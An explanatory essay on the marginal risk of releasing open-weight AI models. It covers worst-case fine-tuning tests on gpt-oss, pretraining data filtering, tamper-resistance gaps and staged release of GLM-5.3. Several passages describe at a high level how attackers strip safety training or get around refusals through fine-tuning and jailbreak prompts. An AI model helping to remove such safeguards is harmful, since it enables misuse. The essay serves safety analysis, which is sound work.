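A dangerous ability isn't by itself an argument against a release, since people may already have it from somewhere else. Marginal risk is the harm that a release adds:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

The second term includes whatever people could do with existing models, search engines and textbooks. A release has negative marginal risk if it leads people to use something safer than they otherwise would.

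If a developer publishes a base model, other people can tune it with public datasets, and somebody will probably publish an unofficial assistant, perhaps with no safety training. Publishing the official tuned version as well therefore adds to misuse mainly until outsiders match it, and it reduces accidental harm for as long as people choose it over the alternatives.

The effect of releasing a tuned model depends heavily on how long outsiders would otherwise need to build an equally capable one. In a hypothetical example, misuse of a capable assistant without refusals causes 10 units of harm a month, and having an official version prevents 3 units of accidental harm a month. If outsiders would need two months, the release adds 20 units of harm from misuse, which its benefits offset in about seven months. If they would need a year, the release adds 120 units, which take more than three years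 to offset, and by then few people are likely to be using the model.

For an ordinary chatbot the delay is probably short, so once the base is public, releasing a tuned version with working refusals looks better than withholding it. This argument is much weaker for models whose most dangerous abilities come from post-training. GLM-5.3 has the same base as GLM-5.2, and according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai attributes all of the improvement to post-training. Someone with only the base would have needed the right tasks, training environments and a lot of computing power to get the same gains. Rufus-Air suggests that a well-funded company can surpass a vendor's post-training within about a year, but most people who might misuse a model have far fewer resources than Amazon.

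Publishing the base weights as well as the tuned ones probably adds less risk. It gives people a version with fewer refusals, but they could get one anyway by altering the tuned model. It also gives researchers the comparison they need to find out what tuning did.

The harm expected without a release changes quickly as other models improve. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open models were about four months behind the best closed ones overall, and in October that they were six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, put the cyber gap at four to seven months for GLM-5.2, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. An open release may do more than bring a danger forward by a few months, because attackers may never get unrestricted access to the closed models. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, for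 example, could build attacks from Firefox fixes, but access to it was restricted.

Judging each release only by its marginal risk also misses how risk accumulates. If every new open model makes misuse 5% more harmful than the one before, no single release looks alarming, but after ten releases misuse is 63% more harmful. A developer therefore also needs an absolute limit on what it will release.

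### OpenAI's worst-case test

OpenAI used both kinds of comparison before releasing gpt-oss. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) covers whether an attacker could train the model to the company's "High" capability level and whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to find the worst that a skilled attacker could do with gpt-oss. They assumed the attacker had millions of dollars' worth of computing and could train the model further, but couldn't build one like it from scratch. The versions they strengthened performed worse overall than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below High. On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored about as well as the released gpt-oss. They concluded that the release might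 slightly increase the biological capabilities of open models but would not substantially advance them. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

Wallace and colleagues strengthened gpt-oss but not the other open models they compared it with, so they probably overestimated how much it added. But OpenAI was judging a model it wanted to release. The comparison also used models from mid-2025, so its finding that gpt-oss added little is no evidence about GLM-5.3, which is far more capable in cybersecurity.

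The general method is still clearly better than reporting how often the released model refuses, because an attacker who can change the model isn't limited by its original refusal rate. Yet as of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported such tests before release.

### Removing the knowledge before training

Preference tuning is meant to stop a model from using dangerous knowledge it has already learned. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep models from learning such knowledge by removing texts related to biological threats from the pretraining data. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. Because the filtering changes pretraining, it protects the base model as well as any tuned version made from it.

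The filtered models knew much less about the dangerous subjects and showed no loss of unrelated abilities. They withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text, more than ten times as much as existing post-training defences withstand. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

A filtered model can still use dangerous information supplied to it, for instance through a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues found that another safeguard helped with this, but no defence they tried withstood an attacker who combined both approaches. The models they tested were much weaker than current ones, and nobody knows whether larger models would need more extensive filtering.

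OpenAI had less success with milder filtering. It roughly halved the amount of some biology data in gpt-oss's pretraining, and Wallace and colleagues found no substantial effect on the model's biological abilities. Casper and colleagues think filtering works best when it removes a whole area of science. It has been less effective against toxicity or willingness to help with harmful requests, which a model can learn from many kinds of text. It may also be a poor fit for cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

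### Sixteen open problems

In their March 2026 review, Casper and colleagues list 16 unsolved technical problems in making open-weight models safer. They also checked what the developers of ten widely downloaded language models had reported about their safeguards.

| Kind of safeguard | Open problems | Developers reporting it, out of ten | Example of an unanswered question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing safer training data | 3 | 6 | Can filtering remove a skill that has both good and bad uses? |
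| Training models to resist tampering | 3 | 0 | How can a safeguard last without harming other abilities? |
| Testing models after tampering | 4 | 1 | Which modifications should a worst-case test include? |
| Releasing in stages | 3 | 0 | How can a developer share part of a model without exposing the rest? |
| Tracing models after release | 3 | 0 | How can an identifying mark survive later changes to the model? |

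The table lists only the safeguards that developers reported. Developers may have used others, but outsiders can't evaluate safeguards they don't know about.

Resistance to tampering is probably the most serious gap. Developers of defences often report that a model resists training on thousands of harmful examples, but according to the review, the best defences have lasted only several hundred training steps when other teams tested them. *Deep Ignorance* reports a far better result of 10,000 steps, though O'Brien and colleagues ran that test themselves. It is unclear how much even this would deter an attacker, because a few thousand steps of training can be quick and cheap.

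Z.ai has since released a model in stages. It announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights while selected security partners evaluated the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. It published the weights on 25 August, three days before its deadline, as noze's *GLM-5.3* reports. A delay like this gives defenders time to prepare, but it doesn't control how people use the weights after release. Irregular tested the released weights and still saw no refusals.

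### Replies from supporters of open release

Supporters of open release argue that defenders also gain from these abilities. A company can run an open model on its own machines to look for flaws in private code, without sending the code to anyone else. Z.ai claims that its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity. Such counts depend on careful checking. According to noze, manual checks in the paper on CyberGym, a test of finding software flaws, reduced 759 crashes to nine confirmed new vulnerabilities. Defenders also have to repair flaws and get the repairs to users, while an attacker may need only one unrepaired flaw. Whether open release helps defenders more than attackers is an empirical question that can't be answered by counting discovered flaws.

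Another reply is that closed models are not secure either. People find prompts that get around the models' refusals, and some have weakened the safeguards through developers' paid fine-tuning services. This is a good reason not to treat a closed model as harmless, but the two kinds of release still aren't equivalent, because the developer of a closed model can block an account or correct a fault for everyone.

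Supporters of open release also worry about who controls closed models, as EleutherAI's researchers did when they released GPT-NeoX-20B. Casper and colleagues, who take misuse of open models seriously, accept that keeping some models closed could hinder science or concentrate a great deal of power. They expect a good outcome to involve both open and closed models. These concerns are a strong reason to have capable open models, but it doesn't follow that every model should be open as soon as it is finished.

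The reply with the most direct evidence is that safety research depends on open releases. DeepSeek-R1 let independent researchers study a model close to the frontier. O'Brien and colleagues published their filtered and unfiltered models so that others could study the effects of filtering. But much of this research doesn't need the most dangerous model available. A developer could publish a smaller model with its data and a checkpoint from every training stage, as the Allen Institute for AI does, and still wait before releasing the weights of a much stronger one.
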